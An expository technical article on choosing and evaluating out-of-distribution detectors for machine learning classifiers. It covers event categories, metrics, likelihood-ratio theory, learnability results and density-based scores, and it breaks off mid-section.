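# Choosing and building out-of-distribution detectors for specified kinds of unknown events

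## What a detector does and which events it may be asked to find

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising, while a machine learning model is in use, inputs that differ from its training data. A trained classifier returns one of its labels for any input of the right format, even when no label applies. An out-of-distribution detector is a second program that runs beside the model and holds back unfamiliar inputs, usually so that a person can deal with them. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reviews uses in autonomous driving, industrial inspection, medical imaging and remote sensing.

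An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from any other distribution. OOD inputs can include a photograph from a broken camera and a sharp photograph of an animal that is missing from the training set. A detector that finds one may well miss the other, so anyone who wants a detector has to specify which other distributions matter.

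The modern form of the problem dates from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which proposed detecting such inputs using the probability of the classifier's most probable class, a number every classifier already computes. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the 2016 paper coined the term "out-of-distribution detection" and showed how to evaluate detectors by reusing public datasets as OOD data.

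### A score and a threshold

Consider a classifier that an animal shelter uses to sort photographs into cat, dog and rabbit. In the notation of Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, the network consists of a feature extractor followed by a classification layer. The extractor turns the photograph into a long vector, the features, which is what the network has computed just before its last layer. The last layer turns the features into one raw number per class, the logits. A function called softmax then converts the logits z₁, z₂ and z₃ into probabilities that add up to one:

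p(class k | x) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

Suppose a classifier is given a photograph of a dog and produces the logits 2, 5 and 1 for cat, dog and rabbit. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 4.7%, 93.6% and 1.7%, and the classifier returns "dog".

A detector computes a score s(x) for each input x and flags x if s(x) is greater than a threshold τ. Here, a higher score always means that the input is more likely OOD, though many papers use the opposite sign. In this convention, Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline score is one minus the highest softmax probability, so the dog scores 0.064. For a photo of a fox, the logits are 2.5, 3.5 and 1. The classifier again returns "dog", but with a probability of only 69%, so the score is 0.31. With a threshold of 0.2, the detector lets the dog through and flags the fox. Other detectors compute their score from the features or the raw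 image, but they also compare it with a threshold.

The score ranks inputs but does not give the probability that an input is OOD, and the softmax probability behind it is a poor guide to how much to trust the classifier. In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits and found that its highest class probability averaged 91%. Real digits mostly received even higher probabilities, so the ranking still separated noise from digits quite well. In 2025, Li and colleagues, who criticise the whole approach, still counted the method among the most competitive detectors on standard benchmarks.

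A detector can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is an ID input that it flags, and a miss is an OOD input that it lets through. Developers usually set the threshold using only ID data. They run the detector on ID photographs that were not used in training and place τ so that 95% of the scores lie at or below it, which means that 5% of these photographs raise false alarms. FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs missed at that threshold, so lower is better. The name stands for "false positive rate", because most of the literature treats ID as the positive class and therefore counts a miss as a false positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced a detector called ODIN and reported a fall in FPR@95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. Test sets have since become harder. Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*,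 note that researchers came to regard the earlier small-image benchmarks as too simple, and that ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has become the most popular choice of ID data.

The other common metric, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), needs no threshold. The curve shows how the two error rates trade off as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen ID input. If three ID photographs score 0.02, 0.06 and 0.30, and two OOD photographs score 0.10 and 0.40, the OOD photograph scores higher in five of the six pairs of one ID and one OOD photograph, so the AUROC is 83%. A detector that guesses at random gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%.

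Neither metric reflects how rare OOD inputs are, and Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC is not ideal when the two classes differ greatly in frequency. Suppose the shelter processes 10,000 photographs, of which 100 are OOD, with a detector whose FPR@95 is 20%. The detector catches 80 of the 100 OOD photographs but also flags 5% of the other 9,900. That is 495 false alarms, so only about one alarm in seven is real. Such a detector might be unusable in a system with few staff to check alarms, even if its AUROC is high.

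### Six categories of event

Both metrics also depend on which OOD inputs the evaluator includes in the test. For years, evaluators usually took a second dataset and called all of it OOD. Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, questioned the practical relevance of this and argued for testing inputs that differ in meaning for a specified context. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticised the standard definition itself, which they call "difference-in-distribution". They warn that its ambiguity may lead people to believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases.

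A more useful unit is the event category, a kind of unknown input that can be described even though nobody knows its individual instances in advance. Six categories cover most of what designers ask detectors to find. Guille-Escuret and colleagues assembled test data for five of them in BROAD, a benchmark built around ImageNet. The sixth, a change of setting or style, is familiar from research on how well models generalise.

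Sensor corruption is damage to the input on its way from the scene to the model. Typical test images have blur, random noise, snow or false brightness. At the shelter, it might be a smear on the lens. In a change of setting or style, the sensor works properly, but the place, equipment, viewpoint or medium is different. Examples include a charcoal drawing of a dog and a chest X-ray from another hospital. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes another example, a radar image taken from a higher angle, which shortens the target's shadow. Li, Kang and colleagues also discuss objects of a known class with unfamiliar characteristics, such as a car with a large bullbar. These fit best under change of style, since the right label is still "car".

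A new class is a kind of object the model has no label for. Datasets for autonomous driving mostly contain cars, pedestrians and other common urban objects, so a kangaroo on the road is a new class for a model trained on them. Researchers distinguish near OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training data, from far OOD inputs, which hardly resemble it. For the shelter's classifier, a fox is a near OOD input and a page of printed text is a far one.

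Guille-Escuret and colleagues believe they are the first to study inputs that contain several known classes as an OOD problem. A classifier that must return one label cannot name both animals in a photograph of a dog next to a cat. In their more worrying example, a system that looks for dangerous objects receives a picture of a knife and a hat and returns "hat".

Machine-generated input comes from an image generator or similar software. It may look ordinary, and the classifier may label it correctly, but an operator may still need to tell synthetic pictures from authentic ones. Attacker-made input is input that someone has altered or constructed to make the system fail. In the most common form in research, the attacker changes each pixel by at most a small fixed amount, so that the classifier's answer changes but a person sees no difference.

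These categories cut across an older division into covariate and semantic shift. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines both formally, starting from training data that follow a joint distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and labels Y. Under covariate shift only P(X) changes, so the input looks different but its correct label is still one of the training labels. Under semantic shift P(Y) changes, and P(X) changes with it. In practice, the field uses "semantic shift" to mean the arrival of a class absent from the training labels. The formula is broader and also covers a spring in which the shelter receives far more rabbits than usual, even though no single photograph is unfamiliar. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (2023) defines covariate shift more tightly, as a change in the distribution of images that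 leaves p(y | x), the probability of each label given the image, unchanged.

Farquhar and Gal divide OOD data in another way, into transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. The table compares the six categories with both divisions. The match with Farquhar and Gal's types is approximate and based on the ordinary meaning of the type names.

| Event category | Example for the shelter's classifier | Kind of shift | Closest type in Farquhar and Gal |
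|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor corruption | A dog seen through a smeared lens | Covariate | Transformed |
| Change of setting or style | A charcoal drawing of a dog | Covariate | Related |
| New class | A fox | Semantic | Complement |
| Several known classes in one input | A dog beside a cat | Neither, strictly | None obvious |
| Machine-generated input | A generated picture of a dog | Covariate, or semantic if it shows a new class | Synthetic |
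| Attacker-made input | A dog photograph with slightly altered pixels | Covariate, or semantic if the original shows a new class | Transformed or synthetic |

Two rows of the table show why specifying events only as covariate or semantic shift is too coarse. An altered photograph and a smeared one both count as covariate shift, and Yang and colleagues' survey lists adversarial examples under that heading, but the altered photograph is the work of an opponent who can react to the detector, while the smeared one is an accident. The dog beside the cat fits neither category, because both labels exist and neither is right.

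Rare inputs should be distinguished from all of these. A hairless cat may be unusual but still belong to the training distribution if the shelter's training photographs included a few. Li and colleagues distinguish anomaly and outlier detection by their purpose, which is to find inputs that differ markedly from other data points. Such inputs may come from sparse regions of the training distribution, without any shift. Neighbouring fields use these terms loosely, however. Yang and colleagues' survey groups anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition and outlier detection with OOD detection in one framework of related tasks. Anomaly detection treats the ID data as a single whole. Open-set recognition also requires the system to classify known inputs correctly, and outlier detection examines a complete set of observations instead of training on one set and testing on another.

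### New sources and wrong answers

A designer who has chosen the categories still has to decide what counts as success. One possible goal is shift detection, which means flagging every input that comes from a new source, whatever the model does with it. Another is error detection, which means flagging every input that the model will get wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel stated these as two problems in 2016, and in one of their experiments the same score worked much better for one than for the other. They trained a model to label the part of speech of each word in Wall Street Journal articles and used its softmax score for both problems. The score separated correctly tagged words from wrongly tagged ones with an AUROC of 96%, but it separated words in weblogs from words in the newspaper with an AUROC of only 61%. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the blogs were unusually close to the training text,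 so the example shows that a text can come from a new source and differ very little in anything that affects the tagger.

The attacked images in Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2023) also show how detecting a shift differs from detecting an error. The ResNet-50 image classifier labelled 74.2% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, and still labelled 68.0% correctly when the pictures were altered to deceive a different network. A shift detector ought to flag all the altered pictures, but an error detector ought to pass most of them because the attack had failed. Guille-Escuret and colleagues therefore score attacks and corruptions both ways. They add that detecting failed attacks can be useful for security, since a failed attempt reveals that somebody is trying.

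For a system that acts on the model's answers, error detection is usually the more direct goal. Guerin et al., in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that designers should judge a safety monitor by its ability to discard incorrect predictions. From experiments on popular datasets, they conclude that good OOD results can give a false impression of safety, and that comparing monitors on OOD detection does not identify the best one for finding errors. When the source of an input itself matters, as with forged images or a failing camera that needs replacing, shift detection is the right goal regardless of the model's accuracy. In novelty detection, according to Yang and colleagues' survey, researchers value unfamiliar inputs as material for later learning, and would want them even if the current model handled them correctly.

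Averly and Chao's *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* defines the whole task as error detection. Let f be the classifier in use and y the true label of an input x, where y may be a known class or a new one. The detector should reject x if and only if f(x) ≠ y. It should therefore reject every photograph of a new class, since f can only return known labels. It should reject a covariate-shifted photograph or an ordinary ID photograph only if f misclassifies it. Averly and Chao call this definition model-specific because replacing the classifier changes which inputs the detector should reject.

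Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) propose an alternative in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They observe that machine learning is meant to generalise beyond the training data, and that a detector which flags every change of appearance works against that purpose. Under their full-spectrum definition, covariate-shifted inputs count as ID and the detector should accept them. They divide test data into training ID, covariate-shifted ID, near OOD and far OOD. In their medical example, the model learns to recognise COVID-19 from chest X-rays collected in one Spanish region. Chest X-rays from two other sources are covariate-shifted ID, bone X-rays and CT scans are near OOD, and pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects are far OOD.

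Averly and Chao compare these definitions with two others. The conventional one tests only new classes, without covariate shift. A stricter one, which they name after the detector G-ODIN, requires a detector to flag every covariate-shifted input. The four definitions treat five groups of input as follows.

| Group of inputs | Conventional | Full-spectrum | Flag all shift | Model-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
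| ID, labelled correctly | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| ID, labelled wrongly | Accept | Accept | Accept | Flag |
| Covariate-shifted, labelled correctly | Not tested | Accept | Flag | Accept |
| Covariate-shifted, labelled wrongly | Not tested | Accept | Flag | Flag |
| New class | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |

The model-specific column would match the full-spectrum column if the classifier labelled all ID and covariate-shifted inputs correctly, and the flag-all-shift column if it labelled every ID input correctly and every shifted input incorrectly. No real classifier meets either assumption, which is a good argument for the model-specific view. The choice of definition also matters in practice, because Averly and Chao (2023) found in experiments that the detectors that did best on new classes were not consistently the best on misclassified inputs, whether shifted or ordinary.

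One drawback of the model-specific definition is that each time developers retrain the classifier, they must work out again which test inputs the detector should reject, and results from the old classifier no longer apply. Its miss rates are also not quite comparable with the conventional FPR@95, because Averly and Chao set their threshold to accept 95% of the correctly labelled ID inputs, whereas FPR@95 uses all ID inputs. Finally, the definition requires the detector to accept inputs that the classifier labels correctly by luck. A classifier that guesses at random among three labels will be right on about a third of nearly black frames.

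### Hard cases

An instruction to "find corrupted images" is incomplete unless it says whether the detector should find the corruption or the resulting error. Suppose the shelter's classifier correctly labels a blurred photograph of a dog. The detector should accept the photograph under the full-spectrum definition, because dog is a known class, and under the model-specific definition, because the answer is correct. Shift detection requires a flag, which would also help a technician who wants to know when a lens has come loose. If the blur worsens until the classifier answers "rabbit", the model-specific definition requires a flag too. The full-spectrum definition still requires the detector to accept the photograph, so a detector that met that definition perfectly would pass a wrong answer on to the user.

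A picture of a dog beside a cat poses a different problem. Guille-Escuret and colleagues hold that either answer is wrong, and that making the classifier more robust cannot help when the correct classification is undefined. The full-spectrum definition gives no clear verdict, because no class is new and yet the input has no single valid label. The model-specific definition gives a verdict only once someone has assigned a true label y. If the shelter's staff label such pictures by the larger animal, and that is the dog, then "dog" is correct and the detector should accept it. If they use the label "more than one animal", every answer is wrong and the detector should flag all such pictures. The share of the picture that the cat occupies also matters. To build their test set, Guille-Escuret and colleagues ranked photographs by the area that the second-largest class covers and kept the top 2,000,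 which avoids the question of how to treat pictures where the second class is barely visible.

A new breed of dog raises the same difficulty of degree. Whether it is a new class depends on the labels. For a classifier with the labels cat, dog and rabbit, it is another dog and at most a covariate shift, but for a classifier of dog breeds, it is a new class, even if it differs from a known breed only in how its ears sit. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found many such marginal cases in existing benchmarks. Some pairs of ID and OOD labels are nearly the same, such as "African elephant" and "African bush elephant", and others overlap, such as "corn" and "food". Some labels describe only part of the image. For example, a photograph labelled "athlete" counts as OOD even though the athlete wears a T-shirt and "T-shirt" is an ID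 class.

Long and colleagues compare the problem to the sorites paradox, the old puzzle of how many grains one can take from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. No exact point exists at which an input becomes different enough to count as OOD, so they propose to measure how different it is. Their method starts from CLIP, a model that represents images and texts in a common space, and learns to split each CLIP vector into a semantic half and a covariate half. The semantic shift of a test image is then the distance from its semantic half to that of the nearest ID image:

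D_sem(x) = min over all ID images x′ of dist(x_sem, x′_sem)

Covariate shift is calculated the same way on the other half. A large image collection was sorted into 64 cells by eight levels of semantic shift and eight of covariate shift, and detectors for an ImageNet classifier were tested on every cell with enough pictures. For most detectors, the AUROC rose by nearly 40 points from the smallest semantic shift to the largest.

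Measuring the degree of shift is better than arguing over labels, but the distances depend on what CLIP represents, and a breed expert might rank the same pictures quite differently. Someone also has to choose the distance from which a miss becomes unacceptable, and that choice largely determines how difficult the task is. Li and colleagues illustrated this in a small 2025 experiment, in which they trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and used it to detect dogs. Dogs are clearly a new class by label, but training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes them from cats, and a standard detector that measures distance between features reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance.

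## Why every detector assumes something about the unknown events

How well a detector separates ID from OOD inputs depends on the probability density p(x) of ID inputs and the density q(x) of the OOD inputs it will meet. The false-alarm rate is the probability under p that the detector flags an input, and the detection rate (one minus the miss rate) is the same probability under q. ID training data contain information about p but none about q, so choosing a score amounts to assuming something about q, even if the designer never states the assumption.

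### The best possible score

If the designer knew both densities, the best score would be the likelihood ratio, q(x)/p(x). Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no test has a higher detection rate, at a given false-alarm rate, than the one that flags x when this ratio exceeds a threshold. Flagging a small region of inputs adds false alarms in proportion to p and detections in proportion to q. A designer who allows a 5% false-alarm rate should therefore flag the inputs with the highest ratio first and continue until the rate reaches 5%. Any other choice with the same false-alarm rate replaces some of these inputs with ones that have a lower ratio, and so detects fewer of the unknown events.

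Since the ratio is best at every false-alarm rate, it also gives the highest possible AUROC, as Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, point out. Unlike most scores, it can also be converted into a probability. If a share α of all inputs is OOD and L is the likelihood ratio of x, Bayes' rule gives

P(OOD | x) = 1 / (1 + (1 − α) / (αL))

For example, if 1% of inputs are OOD and x is 20 times as likely under q as under p, the probability that x is OOD is about 17%.

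Specifying an event category therefore means at least partly describing q. The designer rarely knows the whole density, but a detector only has to rank inputs in roughly the same order as the ratio. A rough statement such as "this fault makes the readings too high" may be enough.

### An example with one number

Suppose the shelter's camera has a light meter that reports x, the natural logarithm of the ratio of brightness to its usual level. Ordinary readings follow N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the designer accepts false alarms on 5% of them.

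Glare from a lamp raises every reading by 2, so q is N(2, 1). The likelihood ratio is exp(2x − 2), which rises with x, so the best test flags the highest readings. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of normal readings and about 64% of glare readings. A designer who had not thought about glare might instead flag readings where p is low, those above 1.96 or below −1.96. This also flags 5% of normal readings but only about 52% of glare readings, because half of the allowed false alarms are very dark readings, which glare almost never produces.

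Now suppose a faulty meter halves every reading. Its readings follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, so they are concentrated where normal readings are most common. Flagging low-density readings catches about 0.01% of the faulty ones, while flagging at random would catch 5%. The likelihood ratio is 2 exp(−1.5x²), which is highest at zero, so the best test flags readings between −0.063 and 0.063 and catches about 10%.

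The table applies all three rules to these two events and to a third, a dirty lens that lowers every reading by 2.

| Rule, each with 5% false alarms | Glare | Dirty lens | Halved readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag x above 1.645 | 64% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Flag x above 1.96 or below −1.96 | 52% | 52% | 0.01% |
| Flag x between −0.063 and 0.063 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 10% |

Zhang and Wischik use a narrow Gaussian, like the distribution of the halved readings, to argue that the well-known failures of density-based detectors can be explained without appealing to deep learning. In the light-meter example, the average log p(x) is −1.42 for normal readings and −1.04 for halved ones, so the OOD readings look more normal on average than the normal ones.

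Even the best test misses 90% of the halved readings, because a healthy meter produces the same values. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove a general form of this limit in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. If some of the OOD inputs fall within the support of p, which is roughly the set of inputs that p can produce, no detector can separate OOD inputs from inputs drawn from p without error, even if it is given p exactly.

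A more accurate model of the ID data would not help here either, since the example already uses the exact density, but a less accurate one might. Li and colleagues use the same two distributions as the glare case, with a detector that models ID readings as N(μ, 1) and flags those with low density. The true value of μ is 0. If the designer sets it to −10, the modeled density falls as readings rise across the normal range, so the detector flags readings above 1.645 and finds 64% of the glare instead of 52%. In this example the AUROC approaches its maximum as μ goes to minus infinity, even though the model fits the ID data worse and worse. Zhang and colleagues show more generally that a wrong model with density proportional to p(x)/q(x) ranks inputs exactly as the best test does. In both cases the wrong model helps only because its error contains information about q.

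### When low density is the right thing to flag

Flagging low p(x) is the same as using the likelihood ratio with a constant q. Zhang and Wischik trace this interpretation to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. If faults make the light meter report values spread evenly between −10 and 10, flagging readings beyond ±1.96 finds about 80% of the faulty readings, and no other rule with 5% false alarms finds more. Even a designer who knows nothing about the events has to decide what they are spread evenly over, so an even spread may not be a neutral assumption.

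Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, make this choice explicit. They start from a known reference distribution μ and define h(x) as the density of the ordinary data relative to μ. If μ has a density of its own, h(x) is p(x) divided by that density. An input is anomalous if h(x) is at or below a level ρ. They then show that finding these inputs is equivalent to an ordinary classification problem. Suppose a computer draws ID examples with probability 1/(1 + ρ) and examples from μ with probability ρ/(1 + ρ). The probability that a given x is an ID example is then

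P(ID | x) = h(x) / (h(x) + ρ)

This is above one half exactly when h(x) is above ρ, so the best classifier for the mixture is also the best anomaly detector for that μ and ρ. This result justifies the common heuristic of generating artificial anomalies and training a classifier to tell them from real data, provided that the artificial examples come from a suitable μ. Steinwart and colleagues stress that μ and ρ therefore together define what an anomaly is. Many popular density estimators implicitly take μ to be uniform, so the designer chooses only ρ.

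### Changing the coordinates

A uniform distribution is uniform only in particular coordinates. An engineer could store the light meter's readings as brightness, e^x, instead of its logarithm. Each reading would contain the same information, but the densities would change. If f is a smooth invertible function of one variable, the density in the new coordinates is

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

The density falls where f spreads values apart and rises where f pushes them together. For inputs with many dimensions, the determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives replaces f′(x).

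On the brightness scale, a low-density rule with 5% false alarms flags readings above 1.646 or below −3.646 on the logarithmic scale. It finds 64% of glare readings, almost exactly as many as the best test, but only 5% of dirty-lens readings, which is no better than chance. On the logarithmic scale, the low-density rule found 52% of each. An engineer who thinks of the scale as a storage format would not expect this difference.

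Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, turn such cases into a general objection. They propose as a principle that, with unlimited data and model capacity, no continuous invertible change of coordinates should alter which inputs count as anomalies, because an input only represents an underlying object or scene, and the anomaly is in the object or scene itself. Density thresholds violate this principle. If the engineer replaces each reading with its percentile among normal readings, the density equals 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, so no reading has a lower density than any other. Under mild conditions, a similar transformation exists for data with any number of dimensions. Other transformations can assign any desired density to each point and can reverse the original ranking.

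The likelihood ratio avoids the problem because a change of coordinates divides p and q by the same factor, which cancels. In Steinwart and colleagues' framework, h is also unchanged, as long as the designer transforms μ along with the data instead of choosing a new uniform distribution afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues reply that Le Lan and Dinh's argument assumes that p is above zero everywhere. An input outside the support of p has density zero in any coordinates, so no transformation can rank it above an ID input. This is correct, so the argument does not apply to density thresholds if the events lie wholly outside the support and the model of p is exact. Zhang and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that the events lie outside the support for image collections as different as animals and house numbers, but acknowledge that nobody can test this. The assumption clearly fails for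 a slightly smeared lens, which can produce images that a clean lens might also have produced. Le Lan and Dinh do not conclude that density is useless, but recommend building prior knowledge into the detector explicitly. One way to do so would be to choose the logarithmic scale because faults are roughly symmetrical on it.

### Every score has a blind spot

Zhang and colleagues prove that every score fails on some events, even if it uses perfect knowledge of p. For any score, there is a distribution q, different from p, on which the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold, so the AUROC is 50%. The theorem requires only that different inputs can share a score. This is true of any practical score for images, because it reduces thousands of pixel values to one number.

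The proof constructs q from the score. For many values of the score, q makes some of the ID inputs with that score rarer and others more common, without changing their total probability. q therefore differs from p, but the score has exactly the same distribution under both, so no threshold on the score can distinguish them.

For example, a light meter that loses the minus sign reports 1.2 when it should report −1.2. The low-density rule treats the two values alike, so it flags 5% of the faulty readings, exactly its false-alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues give a two-dimensional version in which the ID points follow a round normal distribution centred on the origin, so their density depends only on their distance from it. One OOD distribution moves all the points into two opposite quadrants, and another places them on a diagonal line, but both preserve every point's distance from the origin.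 A person would notice either pattern immediately, but even a perfect density model would assign both the same densities as the ID data. The typicality score from *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), which measures how far an input's log density is from the average, misses these changes too because it also depends only on the density.

The theorem applies to detectors that judge one input at a time. A single positive reading is almost no evidence of the lost minus sign, but a healthy meter gives twenty positive readings in a row only about once in a million tries. A specification that lets the detector examine a batch can therefore include events that a single-input detector would largely miss. The theorem also does not imply that the blind spot matters in a given application, since the q it constructs may describe something that never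 happens. But no detector can be good at finding OOD inputs in general, and comparing two detectors is meaningful only for stated events.

### When detection can be learned

In practice, the designer does not know p either and must estimate it from a finite sample. Computational learning theorists study when a learner that sees only ID examples can come close to the best possible detector. Fang and colleagues analyzed this question formally in 2022 and got mostly negative results. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) re-examined it in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* and found more cases in which learning is possible.

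In their setting, the learner is given a collection of possible pairs of distributions, one ID and one OOD, but not told which pair is real. It draws ID examples and then chooses a region to accept. Its risk is the probability of an error on a mixture in which a share α of inputs is OOD. Detection is uniformly learnable if some fixed number of examples is enough, with a chosen high probability, to bring the risk within a chosen margin ε of the lowest possible, whichever pair is real. It is non-uniformly learnable if the learner can always get this close with enough examples, but the number needed depends on the unknown distributions and so can't be fixed in advance.

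When the ID and OOD supports do not overlap, a perfect detector exists, but Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no learner is guaranteed to find it from enough data, even in the non-uniform sense. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and OOD inputs might lie in any of them. A learner risks many misses if it accepts inputs in the gaps and many false alarms if it flags them. If α is the fraction of inputs that are OOD, no learner has an expected risk below α(1 − α) for every pair with separate supports. When 1% of inputs are OOD, this bound is 0.99%, while accepting every input has a risk of 1%. The proof also refutes a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that OOD detection is learnable whenever a perfect rule exists within a set of rules simple enough for ordinary classification to be learnable. In the counterexample, each rule accepts every number from 0 to 1 except one, and no amount of ID data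 reveals which number is the exception.

Learning becomes possible once the designer supplies more information. Suppose every OOD input lies more than a known distance τ from the ID support. The learner can then accept everything within τ of a training example without accepting any OOD input. If τ is 0.5 and the examples are 2.0, 2.4 and 3.1, it accepts all readings from 1.5 to 3.6. False alarms become rarer with more examples. The table lists this condition and the others that Garov and Chaudhuri study.

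| What the designer knows | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| The ID and OOD supports are separate | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known τ separates them | Yes | Yes, if the ID support also has a known maximum width |
| They are separate, and the ID or the OOD density varies smoothly, within known limits | Yes | Yes, if the ID support also has a known maximum width |
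| They are separate, and the ID support is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| They are separate, the ID support is convex, and the ID distribution has a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

Smoothness helps because a density that changes gradually cannot jump from zero to a high value. If the OOD density is smooth, few OOD inputs can lie close to the ID support, so the learner accepts small regions around its training examples. If the ID density is smooth, few ID inputs lie near the OOD support. In that case, the learner estimates the ID density and accepts regions where it is high. Distance-based and density-based detectors therefore correspond to different assumptions.

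A convex region contains every straight line between two of its points, so the learner can accept every point its training examples enclose. This fails if nearly all the ID data lie exactly on the edge of a disc, because the polygon formed by a finite number of examples touches that edge only at its corners. Requiring the ID distribution to have a density rules this case out.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks happen to have such favourable properties. This is plausible, but the positive results are hard to apply in practice. The designer has to know τ or the smoothness limits beforehand and cannot learn them from ID data, at least where they concern OOD inputs. Learning can also require an enormous number of examples. Covering a twenty-dimensional cube ten times as wide as τ takes more than 10¹⁹ balls of radius τ, and each ball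 needs its own training example. Learning this way in the original pixels is infeasible unless the data occupy a small part of the space, which is one reason to measure distance in learned features.

### Do common detectors compute the wrong thing?

Li and colleagues argue that the most popular detectors have a deeper fault than an unstated assumption. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. The task is to decide whether an input comes from a different distribution, so the quantity of interest is P(OOD | x), which is proportional to q(x)/p(x).
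2. Common detectors compute something else. Some measure how uncertain a classifier is about which known label to assign, and others measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data.
3. A classifier trained only on ID classes has no reason to learn what separates them from everything else, so an OOD input can end up with the same features as an ID input.
4. When the features are the same, no function of them can separate the two inputs. This rules out scores based on logits as well, since the network computes logits from features.
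5. Even when the features do differ, uncertainty about the label is not evidence of a new distribution. A dog that looks rather like a cat may be an ordinary ID input with an uncertain label, and a truck may resemble one known class so strongly, in the features that matter to the classifier, that the label is certain.

They conclude that it is misguided to use classifiers trained on ID data to detect OOD inputs. Combining scores, enlarging the network or modelling its uncertainty better would not change what the detector measures. They extend the criticism to density models, because p(x) alone does not determine q(x)/p(x). In one example, the ID data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that learns the frequency of each breed will typically make a dog look about 100 times more unusual than a cat, which is useless for detecting other kinds of animal.

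The third and fourth steps are hard to dispute, and Li and colleagues support them with experiments, including the confusion of dogs with cats described earlier. The argument is weakest where it infers that a detector cannot do the job because it computes a different quantity. A detector needs only a ranking, and a quantity other than the likelihood ratio can produce the same ranking for a particular q. Suppose the shelter wants to find brightness faults, and glare and dirty lenses are equally common. The likelihood ratio for this mixture is e⁻² cosh(2x), which grows steadily as x moves away from zero in either direction. The low-density rule is then the best possible test, although it does not use q.

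Zhang and Wischik's framework generalises this reply. They treat a detector's score as a likelihood ratio between p and a proxy for q. Some detectors flag inputs with high entropy H(x), which measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the labels. For these detectors, the proxy is proportional to e^H(x) p(x), so the implied unknown events resemble the ID data but include more ambiguous inputs. Almost any score has such a proxy, so having one is no evidence that a detector is good. The proxy shows the designer what the unknown events would have to be like for the detector to be the best one. For entropy, Zhang and Wischik say they know of no work on what such inputs look like. The entropy proxy is also zero outside the support of p, where many new classes presumably lie, so it offers little reason to expect high entropy there.

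Li and colleagues say that the user ultimately defines what counts as OOD. They accept that training a classifier with an extra class for "anything else" can work if the examples in that class represent the events the classifier will meet, but they object that this is often unrealistic, as in autonomous driving, where each unknown event may differ from the last. Their criticism therefore applies more strongly to a detector presented as catching any unknown event than to one built for a stated category. For a stated category, the designer can argue that the score rises with q(x)/p(x) and test whether it does. However, if the network gives those events the same features as ID inputs, a better score computed from those features will not help, and the designer needs a different network or different training data.

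## Detectors that estimate how probable an input is

A detector that works on the input itself does not depend on what a classifier learned. One family of such detectors uses a generative model, a network that learns the distribution of ID inputs without labels, and flags inputs with low estimated density. This rule is optimal if the unknown events are spread evenly over the input space. On photographs, however, it can rank OOD inputs as more normal than ID inputs.

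### From a generative model to a score

Most of the experiments use 32 × 32-pixel colour images, each with 3,072 numbers. Training maximises the average log-likelihood, log p(x), of the training images. It does not constrain how the model ranks other inputs, except that the total probability must equal one. Each type of model computes log p(x) differently.

An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, predicts the D numbers in an image one after another, each from those before it:

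log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_D | x₁, …, x_{D−1})

At each position in the image, the network outputs a probability for every possible brightness value. The program takes the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual value and adds up these logarithms over all positions.

A normalizing flow is an invertible network f that turns an image into a latent vector z = f(x) of the same length. Training pushes the latent vectors of ID images towards a standard normal distribution, and the rule for changing coordinates then gives the density of the image:

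log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

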